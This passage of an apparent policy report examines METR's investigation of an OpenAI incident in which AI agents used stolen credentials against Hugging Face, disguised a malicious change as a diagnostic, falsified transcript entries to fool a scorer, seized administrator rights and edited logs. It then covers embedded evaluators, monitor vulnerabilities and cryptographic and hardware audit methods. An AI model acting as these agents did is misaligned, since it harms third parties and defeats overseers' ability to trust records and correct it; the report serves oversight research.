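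METR gives an example of the AI analysts' credulity. An agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and described it as a harmless diagnostic. The AI analyst that wrote up the episode failed to make clear that this description was deceptive. When the team had a second AI analyst review the episode, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change. METR found no case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have noticed.

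This most weakens the findings that a behavior was rare or absent. A sweep of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered telling a human about the hacking, and none that did. Another sweep found few attempts to deceive people. A person can check a reported case of deception by reading the transcript, but if the analyst misses a case, nobody knows which transcript to read. A model from another developer might have had different blind spots, but using one would probably have meant showing OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a competitor's system.

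At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained entries that an agent had falsified. According to the agents' written reasoning, the aim was to fool the automatic scorer, not people. All the cases METR found were small and obvious experiments. METR could not rule out subtler ones, and its first search for deception had missed even the obvious ones.

The copy of the message board may also be incomplete, because OpenAI made it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held the board. METR saw no successful deletions in the transcripts it had, and thought the agents had little reason to delete messages. Some agents also edited log files they could reach, but this did not affect the transcripts METR received, because OpenAI recorded those by a separate mechanism. Future investigations will depend on keeping at least one such record where agents can't change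 it.

### What OpenAI reported about itself

OpenAI published a 37-page report on 26 August, the same day as METR's. It covers the months before the attack, which were mostly outside METR's scope, and contains the facts that look worst for the company. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May, and around 26 May an internal team noticed some of these messages, as well as forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the ExploitGym test and to an earlier version of the message board. The on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run.

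On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of a software service. OpenAI shut down the affected installation, made repairs and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The events that led to the Hugging Face breach began the next day. The leaders of incident response had not understood how much the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some of the signals could have prompted an earlier response.

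OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this, but outsiders can't tell whether the list of missed warnings is complete. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had not agreed to check it. OpenAI hired CrowdStrike, a security company, to validate key findings, which adds some assurance, but CrowdStrike was advising OpenAI and not reporting independently to the public.

Forlini points out that OpenAI's report left out the exact instructions given to the agents and the example messages its staff had shown at Black Hat, a security conference. METR partly fills both gaps by printing many of the agents' messages and explaining that the instructions allowed only one specified weakness and warned that the agent would fail if it used another. Hugging Face had published its own technical account on 29 July, with code and evidence from its servers. The three reports are much better together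 than any one alone, because Hugging Face could describe the damage, METR the agents' messages and reasoning, and OpenAI what its staff knew. But they overlap too little to confirm each other on most points, and OpenAI is the only source for what its staff knew in June.

Where their accounts overlap, OpenAI and METR differ slightly on the agents' motive. OpenAI writes that the agents inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to their tasks, while METR stresses the agents' interest in the scorer. The difference is probably one of emphasis, since METR labeled most agents as expressing both aims.

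### Was the investigation independent?

One of the investigators works at Redwood Research. Its head, Buck Shlegeris, told the New York Times that the outside investigation had covered only a small part of what happened and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thinks the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure is better evidence of how serious the incident was and of whether OpenAI is fixing it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, objected to the secrecy. Outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though the makers also care about intellectual property, and she thinks AI companies can allow the same.

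The terms of the investigation support much of the critics' case. OpenAI chose the dates, supplied the data, controlled the building and could cut the text. It also commented on the drafts, and METR changed their structure, emphasis and tone in response. METR refused payment, which removed one source of pressure but left the others in place. But METR published the limits on its work and its doubts about its own methods, and the critics have not identified a conclusion that OpenAI made it change. Their objection is strongest against anyone who treats the investigation as a verdict on OpenAI's safety, which METR didn't claim to give.

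METR acknowledged in a footnote to its report that it knew a harsh investigation might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. It said this had influenced judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its substantive claims. Few auditors would admit to such influence, and the admission makes METR more believable in general. But readers can't tell which judgment calls were affected, so the admission also gives them reason to suspect that the report's tone is milder than the evidence warrants.

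The worry about deterring companies is realistic while they can refuse investigators, who learn nothing if they aren't let in. It would largely disappear if the law required companies to admit investigators, as it does after transport accidents. The footnote therefore supports compulsory investigations at least as much as it supports gentle ones.

A court may eventually consider some of the questions METR could not examine. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". This is an allegation, and the number depends heavily on what the state counts as an incident. But it concerns whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, which METR's seven questions did not cover.

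### From a questionnaire to embedded evaluators

METR had already tried a broader approach in its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which covered four companies and drew on a questionnaire about key claims. OpenAI updated its answers in June, when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. Unlike a week inside one company, a questionnaire lets an evaluator ask several companies the same questions, but the companies write the answers. The May report also found that AI agents had markedly worse judgment and reliability than human experts. METR cited this finding in August to explain why it could not fully trust its own AI analysts.

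An embedded evaluator is an outside examiner who works inside a developer with access to its internal systems and staff. METR and Redwood tried embedded evaluation at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, a period that overlapped with the Hugging Face investigation. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report, reports that each organisation sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They found several vulnerabilities in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents, including one that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored.

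OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, on 22 October. This time the evaluators had no right to disclose OpenAI's redactions independently, so readers couldn't tell whether the summary had important gaps, which they knew METR would flag in August. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI's wording also leaves unclear what happened to flaws that affected only internal research systems, where the Hugging Face attack began.

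In September Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access". Soon afterwards OpenAI published principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these include time before publication to fix problems the assessors find. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first four organisations.

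| Engagement | Scope | Access | Publication rights | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, Frontier Risk Report, May | AI agents at four companies | Includes companies' answers to a questionnaire | METR published a report | OpenAI updated its answers in June |
| METR and Redwood, Hugging Face investigation, July to August | Seven questions about agents' behaviour, almost all on one week | Six days; transcripts and messages supplied by OpenAI; nine researchers | Full report; OpenAI could redact, METR could say whether anything important was missing | Repairs out of scope |
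| METR and Redwood, embedded pilot, July to August | OpenAI's monitoring system up to 21 July | Three weeks; code, documents, some staff | Broad summary; no independent disclosure of redactions | OpenAI reports fixes; evaluators have not verified them |
| Apollo Research, from November | Whether models could covertly work against the developer, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training data, monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Second stage of the same assessment |
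| METR, from November | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Samples of model versions, logs and monitoring records | Disclosure period before publication | A wider check of monitoring, not yet agreed |
| Transluce, from November | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; selected models, tests and results | No public results on internal-only models | About eight weeks planned for early 2027 |
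| Goodfire, from November | Finding faults in training runs by studying models' internals | Internal models and systems; amount unspecified | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings public | Continuing collaboration |

The November programme gives outsiders more time than METR had in August, and Apollo's redaction terms are better than the pilot's. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and which questions it couldn't assess. Its work is also close to an audit because it will test specific claims, for example that OpenAI's training did not reward models for subverting their developer. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a similarly well-defined task, a review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and other bad behaviour.

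Embedded assessors still have less access than OpenAI's employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective, which had found the German wiki, as pointing out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. OpenAI responds that assessors can ask to meet other employees, that embedded assessment has no established standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

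This was the second time in four months that METR got a narrower scope than it had proposed. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's new assessment is "less expansive" than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had outlined. Mother Jones adds that in October METR had asked for access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. It argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what the assessors examine. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but notes that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An auditor of the company would start with that question, and it is the one the missed alerts of June raise most directly.

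Apollo's agreement also restricts when it can publish what employees tell it. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week in March, Apollo may publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it from other evidence. The rule is fair to the company, since engineers can be mistaken. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the statement, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. That right is valuable because it lets readers learn that a gap exists and roughly where.

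Employees may still hesitate to talk to assessors because of dismissals at OpenAI, whether or not they were justified. thezvi reports that the company had recently dismissed three safety researchers who worked closely on the METR investigation, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. All three criticised the November terms. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access and asking colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" Altman had already promised the access publicly.

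### The fear of leaks to rivals

AI companies worry that embedded evaluators could carry proprietary information to competitors, according to the Reuters report on the pilot. The risk is real, because few organisations do this work, they tend to serve several developers, and evaluators can't forget how one company trains its models when they visit the next. Working with several developers is also what made METR's comparison of four companies useful.

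OpenAI has dealt with this mainly by controlling where outsiders work and what equipment they use. During the pilot, staff accompanied the evaluators, who used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. The Hugging Face investigators could study the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices. The November protocols add a secure on-site environment, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

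Keeping the records on site makes the findings less reliable. METR wrote much of its report off site and sometimes couldn't go back to the evidence. The report describes one agent that seemed to agree to an experiment likely to ruin its own task, but METR could not confirm that the agent went through with it. In another case, METR found many relevant excerpts but failed to collect them before leaving. Giving evaluators supervised access until publication would fix this without letting any files out of the building. Cooling-off periods shrink an already small pool of people who can do the work, although they don't limit what an evaluator can examine.

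## How a classified or secret system can be checked

OpenAI could let METR read its logs because the logs belonged to OpenAI. A company that works on a classified system can't make that choice, because national law determines who may see the system. Governments usually have these systems checked by reviewers who already hold security clearance. Everyone else has to rely on what those reviewers publish, or on technical methods meant to prove facts about a system without revealing it.

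### Inspectors general

US inspectors general audit and investigate government agencies from within and report to Congress. One recent review concerned Maven, a military AI program that finds, labels and tracks objects and people in images from aircraft and satellites. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency runs the imagery side of the program. The agency's inspector general and the Pentagon's set out to assess how well the agency had built Maven into its work and supplied it to the armed forces. They announced the review in *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven* (DoD OIG, 2024) and issued their report 17 months later, in February 2026.

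The Pentagon's office of inspector general (DoD OIG, or Department of War OIG under the Pentagon's newer name) offers no redacted version of its classified report, *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven*. The report's public entry lists one recommendation, and the text of that recommendation is "Report is Classified". The NGA's inspector general, who worked on the same review, disclosed more. In the *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026), NGA OIG reported that the agency had made "significant progress" and followed department policy, but had no formal process for prioritising and standardising Maven's AI capabilities. The inspectors recommended that the agency write one, with milestones and a procedure for handling user requests.

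The US government can learn a good deal from a review like this, because the inspectors have a legal right to the staff and materials they need and can return to see whether an agency has acted. In June 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general began such a follow-up, the *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (Department of War OIG, 2026), which covers three earlier evaluations of AI, two of them classified.

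The public summary contains a few sentences about Maven. They are useful because few agencies would volunteer that a military AI program lacked a formal process. But the summary gives no error rates, so readers can't tell how often Maven misidentifies objects or people. The inspectors may not have measured this, because their stated objective was to assess how well the agency had adopted the program.

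Even a reviewer with clearance and full legal powers can have trouble establishing that they have seen everything. The inspector general for the whole US intelligence community has a legal right to "direct access" to any information the office needs, however secret. But in its *Semiannual Report* (IC OIG, 2026), the office complained of substantive delays, with details given in the classified version. The office has no technical access of its own to most records outside the office of the director of national intelligence, so it often has to request them through units "closely associated with or even led by subjects" of the inquiry. This creates opportunities for concealment.

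The same difficulty arose in an ordinary financial audit of the NGA. An outside accounting firm declined to give an opinion on the agency's 2025 accounts because it couldn't get enough evidence. Its recommendations included adding "floor-to-book" checks to the annual inventory, in which staff pick a piece of equipment on the floor and look for it in the records. These checks can find unrecorded equipment, which staff will miss if they only check that recorded items are present. An inspector looking for undeclared AI systems would likewise have to start from a running server and look for the file that accounts for it.

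Legislators can act on findings they are not free to publish. The director of national intelligence must send the inspector general's report to the congressional intelligence committees within 30 days. The inspector general's office says its earlier work with Congress on the director's use of AI led to several new provisions in the intelligence authorization act for 2026. The public can read those provisions, but not necessarily the evidence behind them. The inspectors also follow published standards, so outsiders can at least know what rules they were supposed to follow. The standards for audits come from the Government Accountability Office, the US national audit office.

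### Government testers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests AI models themselves, while inspectors general mostly review how agencies manage AI. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, and specialists from other agencies can take part. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that CAISI would test the three companies' models in classified environments. In its announcement, NIST says only that the agreements "support" such testing.

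A cleared tester working in a classified environment can ask a model about weapons or military networks and compare its answers with secret information, which a private auditor couldn't do. But the questions, the answers and perhaps even the overall result may then be classified too.

The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported in June that White House officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented a new executive order (carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*). CAISI kept testing internally, so the government could still learn from the results but the public could not. The administration's framework for testing frontier models was also still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). If a company had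 announced that its model passed, the public could not have checked what passing required.

CAISI published at least one more assessment, of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. The model's weights are public, so other researchers can run their own tests and compare their results with CAISI's. They can't do this for the unreleased American models among CAISI's 40 evaluations, where independent confirmation would be more useful.

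By late November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its public description gave it the lead on unclassified evaluations only. The same page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments as one of the centre's duties. A foreign regulator who reads a favourable report on an American model should know that the testers' employer has this duty, though it doesn't make the tests wrong.

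Companies sometimes publish what government testers found. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI combined two software flaws in ChatGPT Agent with a technique for hijacking agents. The attack worked about half the time. It could have let an intruder control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Britain's AISI, which had access to the chain of thought of the model that monitors users, looked for ways around OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

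These examples show that government testers can find serious faults that a company has missed. They probably also make the outcomes look better than they usually are, because a company is most likely to publish a fault after fixing it. Published accounts would leave out any flaw that a government kept secret for its own intelligence service to use.

### What a foreign government receives

Suppose C asks whether a classified AI agent belonging to A's military could break into C's hospitals. A's inspector general may have studied this question, but C will probably receive only a short public summary, if there is one, and an assurance from a diplomat. C can't read the evidence, question the staff or find out what the inspector left out.

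C also has to consider who the inspector works for. In the United States, the president appoints the intelligence community's inspector general with the Senate's consent. The law requires the president to choose without regard to political affiliation, but the inspector is still an official of the government under review. If the inspector reports that everything is in order, C can't tell whether that finding came from a careful review or was made because it suited the government.

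The reviewer's past record helps C a little in judging its findings. An office that has publicly complained about its own access has shown that it is willing to embarrass its government, so its favourable findings deserve more trust than a press release. But C sees only the criticism the office was free to publish, and does not know how much remained classified.

Running its own test would give C much better evidence. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes how British and American institutes tested o1 together before its release in December 2024. Britain therefore did not have to rely on an American summary. But o1 was a commercial product, and A is unlikely to hand over a military system in the same way. Even commercial models can become unavailable, as Britain found when it briefly lost access in 2026. C therefore needs evidence it can check without possessing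 the system.

### The information barrier

Nuclear inspectors have worked on this problem for decades. Before a country dismantles a warhead, an inspector wants to confirm that the sealed container holds one. A radiation detector could help, but its full readings would reveal secrets of the warhead's design. The proposed solution is an information barrier, a set of sealed electronics between the detector and the inspector. It compares the readings with criteria both countries have agreed on and shows the inspector only a green or red light.

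The device could, for example, test whether the plutonium is weapons-grade by measuring the ratio of two forms of the metal. The container passes if it holds less than a tenth as much plutonium-240 as plutonium-239, and the inspector never sees the ratio.

Both countries have reason to distrust the box. The host worries that it secretly stores readings, and the inspector worries that it shows green for anything. To reduce these risks, they can design simple electronics together and test the box on material whose contents both already know. They can also build several copies and choose one at random to use.

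Suppose the host builds ten copies of the measuring device, and the inspector picks one at random to measure the warhead and another to take apart. A cheating host succeeds only if the inspector measures with a rigged copy and dismantles an unaltered one. The host's best strategy is to rig five, which gives it a 28% chance. If the inspector dismantles three copies, the host does best by rigging two, and its chance falls to 13%. The host never has to release the device that measured the warhead, so the readings stay in the country.

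C and A could try the same arrangement with an AI agent. They would agree on a test and run it inside a sealed computer that outputs only "pass" or "fail". But a model is much easier to fake than a warhead, because a state can copy a model in minutes and train the copy to pass, while it can't easily produce a second lump of weapons-grade plutonium for the inspector. C would therefore need to know that the model being tested is the one A's military uses.

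### Sealing the logs on the day

A cryptographic commitment can help with checking a secret system by showing whether a file has changed since a particular time. Software turns the file into a short fingerprint, commonly 64 characters long. Changing a single comma produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same fingerprint. The developer publishes the fingerprint and keeps the file. Anyone who later receives the file can recompute the fingerprint and compare it with the published one.

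Suppose the developer's agents completed 1,000 runs on 26 February 2027, the day of the hospital intrusion. The developer's software numbers the logs, adds a long random number to each so that outsiders can't confirm guesses about its contents, and computes a fingerprint for each. It combines the fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one fingerprint remains. At midnight the developer sends that fingerprint and the number of logs to a public register. Several organisations keep copies of the register, so the developer can't quietly replace the entry.

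In September an auditor from C picks 100 of the 1,000 log numbers at random. For each, the developer hands over the log, its random number and about ten other fingerprints. The auditor uses these to recompute the final fingerprint and compares it with the one from February. If they match, the log hasn't changed since the developer sealed it. The auditor learns nothing about the contents of the other 900 logs.

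If somebody at the company rewrote 20 of the 1,000 logs in March, the auditor has about an 88% chance of picking at least one of them. If somebody rewrote only the log of the hospital run, the chance is 10%, so the auditor should also ask for every run that was active at 02:10, when the hospital's records show the login. Alternatively, a computer that both sides trust could recompute the fingerprints of all 1,000 logs, which would catch any later change without anyone reading the files.

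| What the developer did | What the auditor finds | Does the commitment expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrote a log in March | The fingerprints don't match | Yes, if the auditor checks that log |
| Deleted a log in March | A sealed number has no file | Yes, if the auditor asks for it, but the contents are gone |
| Left the login out of the log on 26 February | Everything matches | No |
| Ran the agent on a system that never sealed its logs | Everything matches | No |
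| Sealed the logs only on 5 March | Everything matches, but the date is a week late | The delay is visible; any earlier editing is not |

A log can be false from the start even if no one at the company lies. During the Hugging Face attack, agents falsified their own transcripts, and a commitment to those transcripts made the same night would have preserved the false entries.

The commitment is much more useful when someone else has a record of the same event. The developer seals its logs on Friday and learns of the intrusion on Monday, so it commits to a version of events before it knows what the hospital recorded. If the sealed log of the run omits the login, the hospital's log will contradict it, and the developer can't produce a corrected log that matches the commitment. If the whole run is missing, the hosting company in B may still have a record of traffic that doesn't correspond to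 any sealed log.

Cryptographic commitments would also have helped METR, which had to take OpenAI's word that the transcripts it received were unredacted. If software had recorded a separate fingerprint of each log entry as the agents worked, METR could have detected a missing entry. This takes little computing, and developers could start doing it now. They would also have to keep the logs, because if they delete them after 30 days, the fingerprints prove only that some entries once existed.

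### Proving a result without the file

With a commitment, the auditor still has to read the sampled logs. A zero-knowledge proof would remove that requirement, because it lets someone verify that a statement is true without learning anything else.

The standard illustration uses a red ball, a green ball and a colour-blind examiner. The examiner holds the balls behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Someone who can see the colours then says whether he swapped them. A person who was guessing would be right half the time, and would have about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, the examiner is convinced that the balls differ in colour, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

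A developer that has published a model's fingerprint could use the same principle to prove, for example, that the file with that fingerprint never tried the leaked password when run on 1,000 mock login pages. Software translates each arithmetic step of the run into equations and produces a proof that the developer has a set of numbers satisfying them all. C can check the proof on its own computers without trusting the developer or the maker of the developer's chips, and it learns nothing about the weights beyond the result.

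Such a proof would suit rival governments very well if it could be produced fast enough. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method as "orders of magnitude slower" than running the test on protected hardware. If producing the proof took 1,000 times as long as the run, a ten-minute test would take about a week. That might be acceptable for a treaty inspection, but not for checking an agent that works all year. The proof also covers only the inputs it includes, so it can't show that the mock pages resemble anything the agent would find on the internet.

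### A sealed computer that signs its results

Secure hardware enclaves are much closer to practical use. An enclave is a protected area inside a computer chip that encrypts its memory, so that even the owner of the machine shouldn't be able to read what happens there. Schnabl and colleagues built a system in which an auditor and a developer who don't trust each other can use one to run a test. It works as follows:

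1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test program and its questions.
2. The enclave starts from a published software image and creates a new encryption key. The chip signs a statement identifying the software and the key.
3. The developer and the auditor check the signature. The developer then encrypts the model, the auditor encrypts the test, and both send their files to the enclave.
4. The enclave decrypts the files, computes their fingerprints, runs the test and produces a single overall result.
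5. The chip signs a statement that ties the result to the fingerprints of the model and the test, and the enclave sends it to a public register.

A customer can later ask for a signed confirmation that an answer came from the model with that fingerprint. This partly solves the problem of audits going out of date unnoticed. If the developer trains the model further, the fingerprint changes, which shows that the old audit result no longer applies.

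Schnabl and colleagues tested the system on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with 8 billion weights. They used 500 prompts from each of three standard tests, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic output. They compared the enclave with an ordinary processor and with a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs AI models.

| | Enclave | Ordinary processor, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
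|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Time for 100,000 tokens | about 15 hours | about 14 hours | about 8 minutes |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| General-knowledge score | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

Schnabl and colleagues' headline figure for the extra cost over a GPU is 21.7 times, but that is for the ordinary processor. The prices in the table give about 48 times for the enclave. Most of the slowdown comes from using an ordinary processor, since the enclave itself reduces speed by only about 10%. The researchers expect that a version using GPUs with built-in protection could reduce the overhead to about five times.

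The lower score matters more than the cost. Fitting the model into the enclave required compressing it by storing its weights less precisely. The system can prove that the compressed file came from the original, but not that the two behave alike. An auditor looking for a break-in that happens once in 10,000 runs would have good reason to worry that they might behave differently.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a later pilot in which two outside testers examined a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in GPU enclaves. The testers were Singapore's AI safety institute and AVERI, the institute where Brundage works. Neither could see the model's weights, and Google couldn't see their questions or the model's answers. Keeping the questions secret prevents the developer from training the model to answer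 them, but it doesn't stop the model from recognising that it is being tested.

OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the software, has an interest in the pilot looking successful, and its announcement gives no cost or running time. Still, the pilot is a considerable advance on a 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK's AISI, which used only public assets (the old GPT-2 model and part of a published biology dataset).

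Governments are interested in using the method for their own secrets. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced joint research on evaluations in which models, data or test questions must stay confidential, including for national-security reasons. The agreement covers research, so it doesn't show that anyone has tested a classified system this way.

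### Trust in the chip maker

An enclave's signature is only as trustworthy as the company that made the chip. In Schnabl and colleagues' prototype, everyone has to trust Amazon, which supplies the enclave hardware. If Amazon's signing key leaked, or a government forced the company to misuse it, somebody could sign a result for a test that never took place. C might accept this risk for an American commercial model, but China would have little reason to accept it for an American military one.

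Enclaves also have flaws. Schnabl and colleagues cite research on side channels, which let an attacker infer secrets from signs such as timing, and on attacks that cause the chip to misidentify where its data is stored. The signed statement identifies the enclave's software, so users can reject a version with a known vulnerability, but this doesn't protect them from vulnerabilities that nobody has discovered yet.

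Running the same test on chips from several makers helps guard against false results but increases the risk that the model leaks. Suppose there are three makers, and each enclave independently has a 5% chance of being compromised. An attacker must control all three to make them agree on a false result, and the chance of that is about 1 in 8,000. But a thief needs only one compromised enclave to steal the model, and the chance that at least one is compromised is 14%. A would therefore want fewer makers than C would.

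Another approach is to monitor the chips from outside. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes using devices that both countries have vetted, some to intercept data passing between chips and others to measure power use. A small computer cluster that both countries trust could then repeat parts of the declared work and check that the results match. Countries could add some of these devices to existing data centres without replacing the chips. But Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get round both chip-based and external methods until researchers solve a long list of technical problems. The study is a RAND working paper without formal peer review, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that much of what they propose has not been built or tested.

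### Systems nobody declared

All these methods start with a model or log that someone has submitted. Baker and colleagues therefore treat undeclared systems as a separate problem with two parts. Inspectors have to account for all the computing in the data centres they know about and establish that no large hidden data centres exist.

Inspectors can compare a known data centre's electricity use with the amount its declared work should need. Suppose the meters record 20,000 megawatt-hours in three months and the declared work explains 19,000. The remaining 5% could have powered an undeclared system, but it might also be an estimation error if inspectors can predict the power use of declared work only to within 5%. With that margin of error, a developer could keep about 500 chips in a 10,000-chip data centre busy on undeclared work without creating a clear discrepancy.

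This method is meant for large projects. Baker and colleagues limit their study to uses of thousands of chips over several months, which would cover training a frontier model. The agent that entered the hospital needed only a few rented servers for one night. A country could comply fully with a verified treaty on large-scale AI and still cause the hospital incident, and the treaty's monitoring would not record it.

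For hidden data centres, inspectors would depend more on people and on intelligence agencies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also recommends whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff, and notes that secret internal systems are harder to monitor than those a company has released. The chance that someone reports a project depends heavily on how many people know about it. If 200 people know about an undeclared project and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a year, there is an 87% chance that at least one will, compared with 10% if only ten people know. Classified projects limit how many people know and select them for loyalty, so whistleblowing probably works worst there.

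The same work recommends keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military sites. Inspectors could then enter a data centre without seeing anything else the host wants to protect, and the host would have less excuse to refuse them. But a military that already runs AI on its own bases would have to move those systems or leave them outside the agreement.

The highest assurance level that Brundage and colleagues propose isn't yet feasible even for a cooperative commercial developer. A foreign government trying to inspect another country's military would have a harder task.

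### Claims that a computer cannot settle

An enclave can sign a statement about a result that a program computes, such as that a model with a certain fingerprint tried the leaked password on none of 1,000 mock pages. Nobody has written a program that computes whether a model is safe, so an enclave can't sign a statement that it is. Baker and colleagues make the same distinction for treaties. Even if inspectors can verify that a model scored below an agreed limit on a risk test, somebody still has to judge whether staying below that limit makes the world safer.

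A signed, mathematically verified result looks more authoritative than a paragraph from an inspector general, which may make it easier to forget that the test behind it may be poor. If A chose 1,000 easy pages for the test, the proof would be valid but C would learn very little. C should therefore spend at least as much effort negotiating the test as checking the signature.

A also has reasons to limit C's testing. Each result reveals something about the system, and C could learn a lot about a military agent's weaknesses by asking for hundreds of slightly different tests. A pass-or-fail answer and a fixed number of tests would limit what C learns, as the red and green lights do for a warhead. But if A's agent fails, C learns that A has a dangerous system and may learn nothing about how to defend against it.

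Connecting a test result to the system in use is also hard. Customers of a commercial model can check that they are talking to the version that passed. C's hospitals can't do this with an agent that A's military uses to break into their systems, because A won't send them a signed confirmation of which version it is using. C can know that A has a model that passed, but can't confirm that A has deployed it.

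Cleared reviewers remain better than technical checks at answering questions about organisations. The Maven inspectors found that an agency had no formal process for deciding which AI capabilities to develop. They could learn this only by examining how the agency worked, since a model's fingerprint would not have revealed it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that AI systems could eventually do some confidential reviewing, for example by checking code for compliance without disclosing it. An AI reviewer inside an enclave might read A's classified procedures and send C a one-word answer. But METR's AI analysts often believed what they read too readily, and C could not check the answer against the procedures, whereas METR could go back to some of the transcripts.

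## How aviation, nuclear power and financial audit handle secrecy across borders

Governments needed evidence held in other countries long before AI agents existed. An airliner designed in one country can crash in another, fallout from a reactor can drift across a border, and a company can sell shares in New York while keeping its accounts in Beijing. Aviation, nuclear power and financial audit all have rules for getting some of the evidence to the people who need it.

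### Who investigates an air crash

The *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), known as the Chicago Convention, is the founding treaty of international civil aviation. Article 26 requires the state where a foreign aircraft crashes to hold an inquiry if anyone died or was seriously injured, or if the crash points to a serious technical defect. Annex 13, published by the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, as *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2020), sets out the procedure and gives different states different roles in the investigation. Most of these roles have a counterpart in the invented hospital case.

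| State under Annex 13 | Main rights and duties | Counterpart in the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| State of Occurrence, where the accident happened | Leads the investigation, protects the evidence, notifies the others | C, where the hospital is |
| States of Registry and of the Operator | Supply relevant information; may each send a representative | A, where the company that ran the agent is based |
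| States of Design and Manufacture | The same, and may bring advisers from the manufacturer | A, where the company trained the model |
| A state whose facilities the aircraft used | Supplies any pertinent information it has | B, where the rented servers are |
| A state whose citizens died or suffered serious injury | May send an expert to the site and receives the final report | The home country of a foreign patient |

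Under these rules, C would run the investigation, and A would have to hand over all the relevant information available to it. A's representatives, assisted by advisers from the developer, could examine the evidence, get copies of documents and join discussions of the cause. The developer would take part but not control the investigation. After the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, OpenAI set the dates in scope and supplied nearly all the data.

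The state of occurrence must notify the others with a minimum of delay, even if some details are missing. OpenAI's promise to alert Singapore once it was confident that an incident had occurred would not meet this standard.

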